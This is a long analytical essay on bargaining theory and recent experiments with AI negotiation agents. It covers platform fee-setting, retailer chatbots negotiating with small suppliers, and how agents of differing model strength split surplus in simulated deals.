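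The platform could make refusal risky. It might open at 21 and, if refused, drop to 12 half the time and end the talks the other half. A low-cost workshop gains 9 by accepting and has an even chance of gaining 18 by refusing, so it may as well accept. The platform then earns 21 from the low-cost workshops and 12 from half of the others, an average of 13.5 per workshop.

This is halfway between 15 and 12. On average, each workshop fares as it would if the platform tossed a coin to choose between posting 30 and posting 12. Riley and Zeckhauser's proof rests on the same idea. Any haggling policy earns what some mixture of posted prices would earn, and a mixture can't earn more than the best price in it. So the platform should post 30 and refuse to negotiate. The workshops lose out, because the high-cost ones leave, although each could have added 12 to the surplus, and the low-cost ones get nothing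 beyond their outside option.

The proof assumes that buyers care only about the average result. Riley and Zeckhauser note that a seller can get more out of cautious buyers by making them bid without knowing which bids it will accept. *Possibly Final Offers*, a later paper, finds that when buyers dislike risk, a seller can also gain by making offers that may or may not be final. A workshop that makes most of its sales on one platform has good reason to be cautious, so the platform might do better with uncertain negotiations than with a posted fee.

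### How software can make a refusal credible

Once a high-cost workshop has refused a fee of 30, the platform is better off accepting 12 than getting nothing. A manager with the authority to cut the fee will be tempted to, and workshops that expect this will hold out. Riley and Zeckhauser suggest that large stores can resist the temptation because they have a reputation to protect, while the owner of an antique shop on a country road cannot.

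A company can also resist by giving its software agent a minimum fee of 30, with no power to go lower and no manager to ask. The workshop then gains nothing by refusing that minimum, because nobody in the conversation can be persuaded to lower it. Riley and Zeckhauser compared the meeting of two committed strategies to a poker game between two computers.

The limit works only if the workshop knows about it and believes it will stay. But a company can rewrite its agent's limits in a minute, and suppliers also have a reason to hold out if the agent passes unusual cases to staff or makes a new offer after a refusal. This kind of commitment probably helps Amazon, which already has a public fee list, less than it helps a retailer with hundreds of buyers who each have some discretion. If Amazon cut the fee for one seller, others would ask for the same. AI would make each of those negotiations cheaper,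 but it wouldn't reduce the lost fees.

### Where Amazon and Google do negotiate

Amazon bargains with its wholesale vendors every year. Heubel's *Success strategies for Amazon vendor negotiations in 2026* puts the average length of these talks in 2025 at 3.2 months. Heubel, a former Amazon manager who now advises vendors, says Amazon can threaten to stop ordering or to remove a product from the Buy Box, the part of the page where shoppers click to buy. A vendor can threaten to cut its advertising and promotions or fill fewer orders. He also warns vendors never to deliver at the old price after the deadline they announced for a new one, because they are unlikely to regain their credibility. Here the weaker side uses the same logic of commitment. Three months of preparation and meetings are easier for a large brand to manage than for a workshop.

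In January 2026, Amazon was asking some vendors for discounts of up to 30%, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Seeks Supplier Discounts Amid Ongoing Tariff Fight*, which cites the Financial Times. In 2025, it had agreed to pay some vendors more for goods subject to tariffs, and in return they guaranteed its profit margin. Suppose Amazon pays 75 for a lamp it sells for 100, with a guaranteed margin of 25. If the shop price falls to 95, the vendor has to make up the missing 5. Amazon now wanted to reverse the increases in what it paid vendors, arguing that tariffs had hurt less than feared. It said its yearly negotiating cycle had not changed.

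The Financial Times' sources were consultants who negotiate for vendors, and "up to" describes the most extreme request. After a 30% cut, the maker that sold its lamp for 72.5 in the earlier example would get 50.75, less than the 60 it costs to make, so such a demand is more likely an opening position than a final price. Marketplace sellers don't receive these demands, but they also have no chance to negotiate.

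Platforms also make private fee deals with sellers they need to keep. In November 2023, Google executive Don Harrison testified about Google's deal with the music service Spotify in a lawsuit that the game company Epic Games had brought over Google's app store rules. Google normally took 15% of subscription payments, or 11% if customers paid through the app maker's own system, but it charged Spotify 4% and 0% respectively. Harrison said that people would not buy Android phones if Spotify didn't work properly on them. Google's lawyers had asked the judge to keep the terms secret because other app makers would want them too. Riley and Zeckhauser foresaw this in a footnote, writing that a company that can get away with it would ideally claim its price is fixed but lower it when it would otherwise lose the sale.

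### When a platform would bargain with small sellers

Low negotiating costs alone are not enough to make a platform give up its posted fee. The platform must also be able to tell low-cost workshops from high-cost ones, or the low-cost ones will claim high costs to get a discount. Platforms may be able to use their data to tell them apart and tailor their offers. Discounts would also have to stay private, as Google wanted.

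The table compares individual talks with the best posted fee in two markets, assuming all this holds, talks cost nothing, and every workshop has a bargaining weight of 0.2. "Keeps" means what a workshop earns above its outside option.

| Market and policy | Platform earns per workshop | Low-cost workshop keeps | High-cost workshop keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% low-cost, posted fee of 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 (leaves) |
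| 50% low-cost, individual talks | 16.8 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 30% low-cost, posted fee of 12 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| 30% low-cost, individual talks | 13.9 | 6 | 2.4 |

Individual talks make everyone better off in the market with a high posted fee. In the market with a low one, high-cost workshops gain a little and each low-cost workshop loses 12. In both markets, the platform gains from talks only if the workshops' bargaining weight is below about 0.3. Above that, it would go back to posting a fee, so small sellers are most likely to be offered individual talks where they bargain badly.

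It isn't clear which market Amazon resembles more. In Marketplace Pulse's 2026 survey of 181 merchants, 42% of those most frustrated with fees were making more of their sales on Amazon, and only 24% were cutting back. The sellers who are expanding presumably still make some profit at the posted fee, and individual negotiation could take it from them. But the number of active sellers fell from 584,000 in January 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026. If high fees drove many of them out, private discounts could have kept some. A platform would probably offer discounts first to sellers who are about to leave, because those discounts cost it the least.

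If sellers negotiated their terms individually, they would also have fewer grievances in common. In April 2026, Amazon planned to deduct advertising costs from some sellers' earnings instead of letting them pay by credit card. Modern Retail reports that a few hundred sellers stopped advertising for a day in protest, and that Amazon postponed the change the day before the protest. Marketplace Pulse calculates that a one-day boycott by even 1,000 large sellers would have cost Amazon only about $3 million, and attributes the delay to the pending antitrust case and Amazon's concern about sellers' mood. If each seller had negotiated its own payment terms, fewer would have had a reason to join the protest.

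## Company chatbots bargaining with human suppliers

When a retailer negotiates through a chatbot, a person usually still represents the supplier, such as a workshop owner or a sales manager with many other customers. Researchers have studied how people behave in that position, mostly in laboratories and once on a working wholesale platform. Their experiments involve companies buying goods or players dividing small sums of money, but none involves a marketplace negotiating its fees.

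### A competitive chatbot and a collaborative one

Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Brave new procurement deals*, asked people to play a supplier and bargain with a buyer that was really a chatbot built on ChatGPT. They ran two laboratory experiments with business undergraduates and one online experiment with professional negotiators. They instructed the chatbot to compete in some conversations and to collaborate in others.

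The competitive chatbot got a bigger discount, better payment terms and a quicker deal. Suppliers trusted the collaborative chatbot more, felt happier with the outcome and were keener to deal with it again. Their own language became more insistent and intimidating when they faced the competitive chatbot, but on average they still ended up with worse terms.

The experiments also varied what the supplier was selling. Some suppliers sold a non-critical item, which a buyer can easily find elsewhere, and others sold a bottleneck item, which few firms can supply. Herold and colleagues found no significant difference between the two and concluded that chatbots can work in many kinds of supplier relationship.

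Bargaining theory predicts a large difference. In the lamp example, the platform could earn 25 by stocking a rival lamp, and the maker earned 12.5. Without the rival, the platform's outside option would be 0 and the maker would earn 10 + 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 25, twice as much. The players may not have felt the strength of a position they had only read about, or the experiments may have been too small to detect the effect. But if real suppliers behave the same way, those with scarce goods are giving chatbots discounts they could refuse.

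### Why suppliers quoted chatbots a higher price

The best field evidence comes from 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform in China, where buyers ask suppliers for prices through a chat window. For *AI and Procurement*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2022) worked with a trading company that bought car accessories there. Almost 4,000 suppliers received a price request from a man, a woman or a chatbot. In one part of the experiment, the request included a message that a smart system would help choose the supplier. Emory Business, published by the business school where Cui worked, gives the average discounts.

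| Who asked | No mention of a smart system | Smart system mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 18.01% | 22.57% |
| Woman | 19.15% | 18.76% |
| Man | 20.96% | 21.04% |

With these discounts, the plain chatbot would pay 81.99 on a list price of 100, 3.7% more than the 79.04 the man would pay. Cui concludes that automation alone doesn't help the buyer, but this leaves out the buyer's time. If asking for a price costs $20 of staff time, the plain chatbot is still cheaper on any order below about $540.

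Cui gave Emory Business two reasons for the higher quotes. The first is algorithm aversion, a general distrust or dislike of machines. The second is that suppliers assume a machine that just keeps asking for prices doesn't know the market and can't make decisions, so they see no point in trying to win it over.

The second reason fits the results better. The message said that the system helping to pick the winner looked for the lowest market price, so a supplier who quoted too much could expect to lose the order. Suppliers who simply disliked machines would be unlikely to offer a lower price on hearing that another machine would help pick the winner.

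Auction theory shows how much a supplier's belief about the number of rivals can affect its quote. Suppose several suppliers each send one sealed quote, the lowest wins, and their costs are spread evenly up to a ceiling of 100. Each supplier then does best to quote its own cost plus 1/n of the difference between that cost and 100, where n is the number of suppliers. A supplier with a cost of 70 should quote 85 against one rival and 76 against four. The buyer can get the lower price without finding more suppliers, as long as each supplier believes that the others are there.

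The message barely changed the quotes that human buyers received, probably because suppliers already assumed that a professional buyer compares prices. The smart chatbot did slightly better than the men, perhaps because a supplier can hope to charm a person into overlooking a higher price.

The message lowers suppliers' average quote to the chatbot from 81.99 to 77.43 on a list price of 100. A supplier with a cost of 70 would see its profit on the sale fall 38%, from 11.99 to 7.43.

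Both the penalty and the remedy may have weakened since Cui and her colleagues published their results, before ChatGPT came out. A supplier contacted by a buyer's software today has more reason to assume that the software has already checked the market, whether or not the buyer says so.

### Making an offer and answering one

People still tend to offer less to a counterpart they believe is AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, put 2,234 Americans into groups of three to divide 12 points. At least two members had to agree on a split, so the third member could get nothing. The screen labelled some players as AI, although every player was human and nobody could see their own label.

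In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled human (£0.73 against £0.88). When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers were 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners. It was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, a situation closer to that of a company's chatbot.

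The pattern changes when the AI makes the offer and the person only has to answer. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 students in Osaka divide 100 points with each other or with the language model GPT-5.4. If one player refused an offer, that player made the next one, up to a total of three offers. After one refusal, a point was worth 60% of its original value to the player who had gone first and 40% to the other. After two, it was worth 36% and 16%.

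As in Rubinstein's model, this game can be solved by working backwards. In the last stage, the first player could claim all 100 points, which would then be worth 36 to them. In the stage before, the second player would therefore have to offer the first player 60 of the 100 points, because 60% of 60 is 36. The second player would keep 40 points, worth 16 to them. So a first player who cares only about money, and believes the second does too, should open by offering 16 points.

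Students offered an average of 41.7 points to each other and 38.2 to the AI, GPT-5.4. It offered exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 first moves. Students accepted 86% of its offers below half and 85% of such offers from other students. A student who turned down 40 points would have had to keep all 100 in the next stage to break even, so those who refused were giving up money, probably to punish an unfair offer.

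In another version of the game, the AI's points could count towards another participant's pay. Students then accepted almost 98% of the AI's low offers. A company's chatbot also earns money for people, though a supplier may care less about a retailer's shareholders than a student does about a fellow student.

After the game, students who had bargained with the AI reported less anger and disappointment than those who had faced a person, and were less likely to say they had retaliated against unfair offers. In the last five of the ten rounds, students were also more willing to accept a low offer from the AI than from a person.

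Together, these experiments suggest that a company's chatbot will do better by proposing terms than by asking for a quote, unless it can convince suppliers that it is comparing them. They also suggest that suppliers may resent a hard demand less when it comes from software than from a human buyer. The loss of trust that Herold and colleagues measured doesn't contradict this, because they compared one chatbot with another. Neither team tested a competitive chatbot against an equally competitive human buyer.

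The evidence on how people respond to AI offers is mixed, however. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and others in which people rejected unfavourable offers from AI more often than similar offers from humans. They also cite Shen and Jin (2024), who found that consumers moved less in their counteroffers when they bargained with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. A small supplier who assumes that the retailer's chatbot has calculated its offer accurately could likewise ask for too little.

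### Language models can be generous negotiators

A company that lets a language model bargain without much instruction may give away more than it needs to. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, 2026) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then ran the same games with two language models from 2024 and with a purpose-built statistical program. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had private values for the other colours. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, they can trade it for green chips and share the $0.70 gain.

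In the version with three colours, the people captured 59% of the possible gains and GPT-4o about 62%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, and the other copies of GPT-4o in its group usually accepted. The statistical program estimated how much the other players valued their chips and proposed the trade it expected to gain most from. Other players often refused, but it still captured between 74% and 80% of the possible gains across the versions.

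People never played against software in this experiment, so it can't show which side would have done better. Qian and colleagues suspect that people would push harder if they realised they were facing a generous model, and that repeated dealings with a program that always pushes for more could weaken people's habit of making fair offers.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but GPT-5.4 was also generous in Osaka. When it refused a student's opening offer, it offered the student an average of 58 of the 100 points in return, and 40 of its 41 refusals left it with less than it would have got by accepting. Fu and colleagues had told it only the rules. Herold's results show that a buyer can get much tougher terms just by changing the instructions, so whether suppliers meet a generous negotiator depends largely on the buyer.

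*AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the paper *Talking terms*, compares language models with people in a more realistic trade. A supplier and a retailer negotiated a wholesale price and an order size without knowing how many units shoppers would buy. With models on both sides, the pairs reached agreement more readily than people had in an earlier experiment and created more surplus, but they divided it less equally. Kirshner and colleagues think the models treat any deal as better than none. When production costs rose, the models playing suppliers accepted thinner margins than human suppliers had.

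Fu and colleagues summarise *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), by Chen and Huang, in which people played retailers in a similar trade and bargained with language models that played suppliers. In most versions, the results were similar to those between two people. The models won higher wholesale prices only when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

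A retailer who carries that risk has little room for a worse price. Suppose a shop buys 100 lamps at 75 each to sell at 100, and is equally likely to sell 60 or all 100. It loses 1,500 if it sells 60 and makes 2,500 if it sells all 100, for an average profit of 500. At a wholesale price of 80, the average profit falls to zero.

Here the software acted for the supplier, so the result applies to small suppliers only by analogy. But many small suppliers bear similar risks, for example when a retailer can return unsold goods. And a freight broker's agent that reads only the number in a trucker's message limits the conversation similarly. If people need words to bargain effectively against software, such buyers' systems put small suppliers at a disadvantage even when the opening terms are fair.

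### When a bigger discount costs the buyer money

Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year with a supplier, and a competitive chatbot gets a discount one percentage point larger than a collaborative one would, saving the company an extra $1,000. If finding and vetting a replacement costs $5,000, the competitive chatbot pays off as long as it raises the chance of losing the supplier that year by less than 20 percentage points. If the supplier makes a part that keeps a factory running, and losing that supplier would cost $50,000, the limit is 2 points.

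The finding that the type of item made no difference is weak grounds for using a competitive chatbot everywhere. The chatbot may win the same discount on two items even when losing the supplier of one would cost ten times as much. Players in an experiment don't bear that cost, because they have no factory that would stop without the supplier.

Suppliers can also retaliate without leaving. A firm that expects the chatbot to demand a 3% discount every year can raise its price beforehand, asking for 103.09 if it wants to end up with 100. The buyer then records a 3% saving but pays what it would have paid anyway. This works less well for a supplier whose old price is already in the buyer's system, so the savings from a first round of automated talks are probably more real than those from a fifth.

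A supplier can also serve an unfriendly customer last when stock is short, or offer its new products to other customers first. A buyer with thousands of small suppliers may hardly notice any one of these responses, and the staff who run the chatbot get credit for the discount long before anyone notices late deliveries. Walmart's suppliers mostly said its chatbot was easy to use, but that is little evidence of how they would have responded to a harsher one.

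### Suppliers who can't afford to refuse

A student in the Osaka experiment who refused 40 points gave up at most 1,600 yen. Only one round in ten counted towards the payment, so the expected loss was at most 160 yen. Many small suppliers risk far more when they refuse a large customer.

Suppose a workshop has sales of $200,000 a year, including $120,000 to one retailer. Its profit is 10% of sales, and another 40% pays for staff and rent that it can't cut quickly. The retailer's chatbot asks for a 3% discount, which would cost the workshop $3,600 a year. Losing the retailer would cost it $60,000 in the first year. On average, the workshop is better off accepting if refusing would raise the chance of losing the retailer by more than 6 percentage points.

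A workshop of the same size that sells the retailer only $10,000 of goods also has a threshold of 6 points, because the discount would cost it $300 and losing the retailer would cost it $5,000. But if it lost the retailer, it would still make a profit of $15,000 that year, while the dependent workshop would lose $40,000 and might have to close. The dependent workshop's owner therefore has good reason to accept the discount even if the risk is only 1 or 2 points.

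Research on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing, mostly suggests that people in a weaker position accept worse offers. A review called *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* lists experiments in which people accepted unfair offers because they saw their own position as weak or had no way to punish the other player. In another, people with a better option elsewhere refused. In a third, however, a feeling of powerlessness made people retaliate. A dependent supplier will therefore probably concede more to a chatbot than the players in these experiments did, though some suppliers will refuse out of anger.

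Dependence also makes the damage harder to see. A student who would rather not deal with the competitive chatbot again can avoid it, but a workshop that depends on the retailer will return for the next negotiation even if it disliked the last one. A retailer that judges its chatbot by how many suppliers leave would therefore conclude that nothing was wrong.

The workshop can still respond by investing less, which none of these experiments allowed. Suppose a new machine would cost $8,000 and cut the workshop's production costs by $10,000. If the retailer's chatbot claimed 30% of that saving in the next round of talks, the workshop would keep $7,000 and lose $1,000 on the machine. An owner who expects this won't buy it, and the two companies miss out on a $2,000 gain they could have shared.

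## What happens when one side has the stronger agent

A workshop owner who negotiates with a retailer's chatbot could use an agent too. Researchers have begun to test negotiations between agents, especially when one side's agent runs on a better language model. One study used real goods and money among colleagues in an office. The others simulated consumer sales, wholesale contracts and freight, and none had a marketplace negotiating its fees with sellers.

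### Second-hand goods in an office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that the company, which makes the Claude models, ran for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Each employee had $100 to spend, and Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their answers became the instructions for an agent, which posted ads, haggled and closed deals without checking with the employee. In the market whose deals the employees honored by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

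The company ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. All four had the same items on sale, so the researchers could compare an item's price under different agents. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

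Across all 782 deals, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These gaps are about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05, which is a better yardstick for an average effect than the $12 median. Opus users also closed about two more deals each. Anthropic warns that the price gap may be overstated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, because the deals weren't randomly assigned. That distinction would matter little to a small supplier, which would also benefit from an agent that finds keen buyers.

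People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 ranked their Opus results higher. Even 19 out of 28 would not have been statistically significant, so some people may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to detect. But everyone in the survey saw their results from all four markets, while a supplier sees only the price its own agent got and has nothing to compare it with.

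### Why weak sellers lost more than weak buyers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property between nine language models. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the list price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

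To estimate the financial cost of having a weak agent, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three older or smaller models as the weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal no matter which pair of models was bargaining.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount off the list price | Payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
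| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | about 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | about 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | about 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.13% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.62% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.94% less |

Weak sellers therefore took in 9.5% less on average, while weak buyers paid up to about 2% more. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) repeats this. But the figures compare what buyers paid, which is the seller's revenue, so the loss of profit must be larger. If a lamp costs 60 to make and has a list price of 100, DeepSeek-R1 would sell it for 93.9 and GPT-3.5 for 82.7, at the average discounts in the table. That 12% drop in price cuts the seller's profit by a third.

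Sellers lost more mainly because two strong agents settled so close to the list price. A weak buyer that paid the full list price would pay only 6.5% more than a strong one, while a weak seller can be pushed down to its cost. A few weak buyers paid more than the list price after revealing a generous budget. The choice of the buyer's model changed the discount by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was selling, but the choice of the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying.

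The list price probably explains the difference better than the seller's role does. The second-hand goods in Anthropic's office had no list price, and weak sellers and weak buyers there lost about the same. Small suppliers in procurement are more like Zhu's sellers. When a retailer's chatbot asks for a discount on an existing contract, the current price works like a list price, and unless the supplier asks for an increase, it can only keep that price or accept a lower one.

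Another benchmark, *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026), seems to point the other way. It tested five models on 111 buying and selling tasks, and every model scored higher as a seller. When different models faced each other, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 83.6 as a seller and 57.6 as a buyer. Under the benchmark's scoring formula, it kept roughly 70% to 75% of the range between the two sides' limits when selling and about a quarter when buying. Selling may be easier for language models than buying, but a weak model could still cost a seller more than a buyer. The results for the two weak models in this test don't settle that, because Llama-3.1-8B fell furthest behind as a seller and Qwen3-14B as a buyer.

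A weak agent can also fail to reach a deal. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, Llama-3.1-8B reached agreement in only 51% of the tasks and Qwen3-14B in 79%, while the three leading models always did. In more than 40% of the weak models' failures, the two sides' prices had come within 5 dollars of each other.

### Contracts that lose money

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, simulated a negotiation much closer to a wholesale vendor's business. A supplier makes a product for 30 a unit, and a retailer sells it for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on how many units the retailer will order and what it will pay in total. Only the retailer knows whether it can expect to sell about 80 units or about 40.

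Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 of these negotiations. In the main tests, where each model faced a copy of itself, 98.9% ended in agreement and the agents captured 95.4% of the possible surplus. But the companies' weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of their negotiations, although they were instructed to reject such contracts. The middle tier did so in 0.6% and the flagships never did.

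Two older models made nearly all the loss-making deals. GPT-4o-mini made them in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is in the same tier but can reason step by step before it answers, made them in 2.9%.

In most of these mistakes, a retailer's agent overestimated sales. Suppose a retailer expects to sell 40 units, give or take 10, and its agent agrees to pay 2,500 for 50. Selling all 50 at 60 each would bring in 3,000, a profit of 500. But on average the retailer will sell only about 39, bring in 2,350 and lose 150. The supplier's calculation is simpler because it only has to check that the payment covers its costs. Supplier agents accepted a loss in 1.4% of negotiations and retailer agents in 5.1%.

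A few lines of ordinary software can check whether a contract is profitable before anyone signs it, as Liang and Xu recommend for weak models. Signing at a loss is therefore the easiest of an agent's faults to fix, for a workshop as well as a retailer. Poor terms in a profitable contract are harder to catch.

### The maker can matter more than the tier

When two copies of the same model divided the surplus, the retailer's share averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Liang and Xu also had the three companies' flagship models bargain with each other. The table shows the retailer's share of the surplus.

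| Supplier's agent | Retailer uses GPT-5.2 | Retailer uses Gemini-3-Pro | Retailer uses Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest model in mixed pairings, partly because it took an average of 67% of the surplus as a retailer. But that average includes its talks with Qwen3-Max, which conceded a lot as a supplier. Qwen3-Max got the largest share of any retailer against each of the three suppliers and the smallest share of any supplier against each of the three retailers. A workshop that used Qwen3-Max to sell its lamps would have kept 23 to 32 percentage points less of the surplus than one that used either of the other two flagships, which performed about equally well.

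The workshop could not have seen the risk from a general ranking of models, because Qwen3-Max is a flagship and reached agreement in all its mixed pairings. The maker's name is still a crude guide, since the retailer's share ranged from 53% to 91% among Alibaba's models, a wider spread than the 30-point gap between Alibaba's average and OpenAI's.

Within one model family, the better model took more of the surplus. Against a retailer using GPT-5.2, a supplier kept 62% of the surplus with GPT-5.2 and 48% with the smaller GPT-5-mini. In the lamp example, where outside options leave only 5 to bargain over, using the smaller model would lower the price by about 0.7 and the maker's profit by about 5%. If neither side had any alternative, they would bargain over the whole surplus of 40, and the same gap would cost the maker 5.8, almost a quarter of its profit. So the quality of a workshop's agent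 matters most when the workshop and its customer both badly need the deal.

### Patience as a line in the prompt

Each agent's prompt stated what share of a deal's value each side would keep after another round of talks. When the retailer would keep 90% and the supplier 40%, the retailer got 71% of the surplus. With the numbers reversed, the retailer got 40%. Bargaining theory predicts 91% and 13% for the retailer, so the side that lost less from delay got more, as predicted, but the splits were much closer to equal.

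In Liang and Xu's analysis, the experiment's design accounted for only about 15% of the variation in the split. These patience settings explained 90% of that share, or about 14% of the total variation, and the models' capability explained 8% of the share. The calculation did not include the model's maker as a factor.

This is somewhat encouraging for small suppliers. In Rubinstein's model, a workshop that is impatient because it has wages to pay gets a small share, but its owner can tell an agent to bargain as if it were in no hurry. In the experiment, however, each agent's instructions stated how patient the other side was, and the agent had no reason to doubt them. A real retailer can judge a workshop's patience by looking up how long it has been in business or noticing that it always asks for early payment.

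### Agents that overlook a strong position

A negotiator with a better offer elsewhere should hold out for more. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this when bargaining over a house. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. People who had bargained over the same house in an earlier study typically settled at $230,000, halfway between those limits. Four small OpenAI models, each bargaining with copies of itself, had typical sale prices between $225,000 and $228,500. When selling, three of the models often revealed their minimum price despite instructions not to.

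The researchers then gave one or both sides either good alternatives and plenty of time, or poor alternatives and a deadline. The models mostly failed to use these differences in bargaining position. When its prompt included details of the house, GPT-4o-mini had a median price of $225,000 in all six scenarios. With o4-mini, the median was $226,300 when the seller's position was strong and $235,000 when it was weak, although a stronger seller should get a higher price.

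Agents like these would reduce the advantage of whichever side has more leverage. A workshop that depends on one retailer would benefit if that retailer used such an agent, but a workshop with a scarce product would get little for its scarcity if it relied on one itself. In the lamp example, neither side's outside option would enter the calculation.

A large buyer will probably fix the fault before long. It can compare how its agent does against suppliers with few customers and suppliers with many, and it can use a pricing formula that accounts for the number of competing firms. Shah and colleagues tested only small models, so they have little evidence for their view that better models don't negotiate better. The flagship models in the supply-chain experiment did respond to a stated advantage in patience, though less than theory predicts.

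### Small language models against purpose-built software

Many companies will not let a language model set prices. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) built nine programs to negotiate freight rates for simulated loads, on behalf of both shippers and trucking firms. Some followed fixed rules for making concessions, some calculated the offer with the best expected result, and others learned from examples or by trial and error. A matching procedure then decided which truck got which load, so a trucking firm could agree on a rate and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

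In a further test, published in November 2026, nine language models that anyone can download bargained alongside three of these programs. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. They did significantly worse than the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better. Trucking firms using the best program earned an average of $69 more per load than the route's reference price, which ranged from $800 to $3,000, while those using Qwen2.5-7B earned $136 less than it.

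That is a big gap for an owner-operator, but the test put the language models at a disadvantage. Each had a single prompt, and none was among the most capable models available. The largest DeepSeek model rarely got a load because its replies took too long on the researchers' one graphics card. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any agent on the shippers' side, though its lead was not statistically significant. The researchers also work for a company that develops freight negotiation software. Still, Qian and colleagues found something similar in their chip-trading game, where a purpose-built statistical program captured more of the gains than people or language models did.

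The tournament also shows how a good agent can fail when conditions change. One program had learned to bargain with a single opponent and no rivals. It won a load for its trucking firm 62% of the time in a balanced market, but only 16% when loads were scarce and truckers had to compete for them. Its owner would have needed a realistic simulation of a crowded market to find this out in advance.

When trucks were scarce and shippers had to compete for them, the nine programs produced no significant differences in the shippers' profits. A workshop with many rivals may likewise gain little from a better agent.

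### Will the larger company have the better agent?

A large platform generally can't buy a better language model for its agent than a workshop can, because AI companies sell their leading models to anyone. If the best model costs $1 more per negotiation than a cheap one, it pays for itself on a $5,000 contract by improving the price by 0.02%. The gaps in these studies are hundreds of times larger. The leading models are also very capable negotiators. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark built on business-school negotiation cases, compared language models with people in 167 sessions at an elite business school and concluded that the leading models negotiate at the level of MBA students.

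A workshop would have to know it needed the better model, though. The employees with Haiku rated their deals as fair as those with Opus did, so they had no reason to ask for an upgrade. An owner who uses whatever agent comes free with the accounting software could lose a little on every contract for years.

Training an agent to negotiate is a more serious advantage. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) first reports 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models. The best performer opened with an extreme price and then conceded enough to close, which won it both the largest share of the surplus and the most deals. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer.

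The researchers then trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on examples of negotiations. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus, but they reached fewer deals. A second stage of training, by trial and error against a frontier model, brought the deal rate back up but lost some of the extra surplus.

A retailer with several possible suppliers for each product can risk using a tougher agent. Suppose training an agent to be tougher raises its share of the gain from a deal from 25% to 50% but lowers its chance of reaching one from 90% to 60%. Its owner's average share of the possible gain rises from 22.5% to 30%. A retailer that negotiates with thousands of suppliers will get something close to that average. But a workshop that makes most of its sales to one customer would have a 40% chance of losing that customer, so it would probably be wise to decline the training.

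Companies that negotiate more contracts also recover the cost of developing an agent sooner. Suppose a company spends $200,000 to train an agent and test it against the models that other companies use, and the agent gets prices 1% better on contracts averaging $5,000. The company gains $50 per negotiation, so it recovers its investment after 4,000 negotiations. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, while a workshop with 20 contracts a year would need 200 years to reach that number of negotiations.

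A software company that served thousands of workshops could spread the cost across them, much as Pactum does for large buyers. The technology isn't secret, since de Avila-Armenta and colleagues have published the code for all nine of their programs. Records of past negotiations are harder to share. A large buyer has seen how thousands of firms respond to its offers, while each firm has seen only its own negotiations.

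### Which models the studies tested

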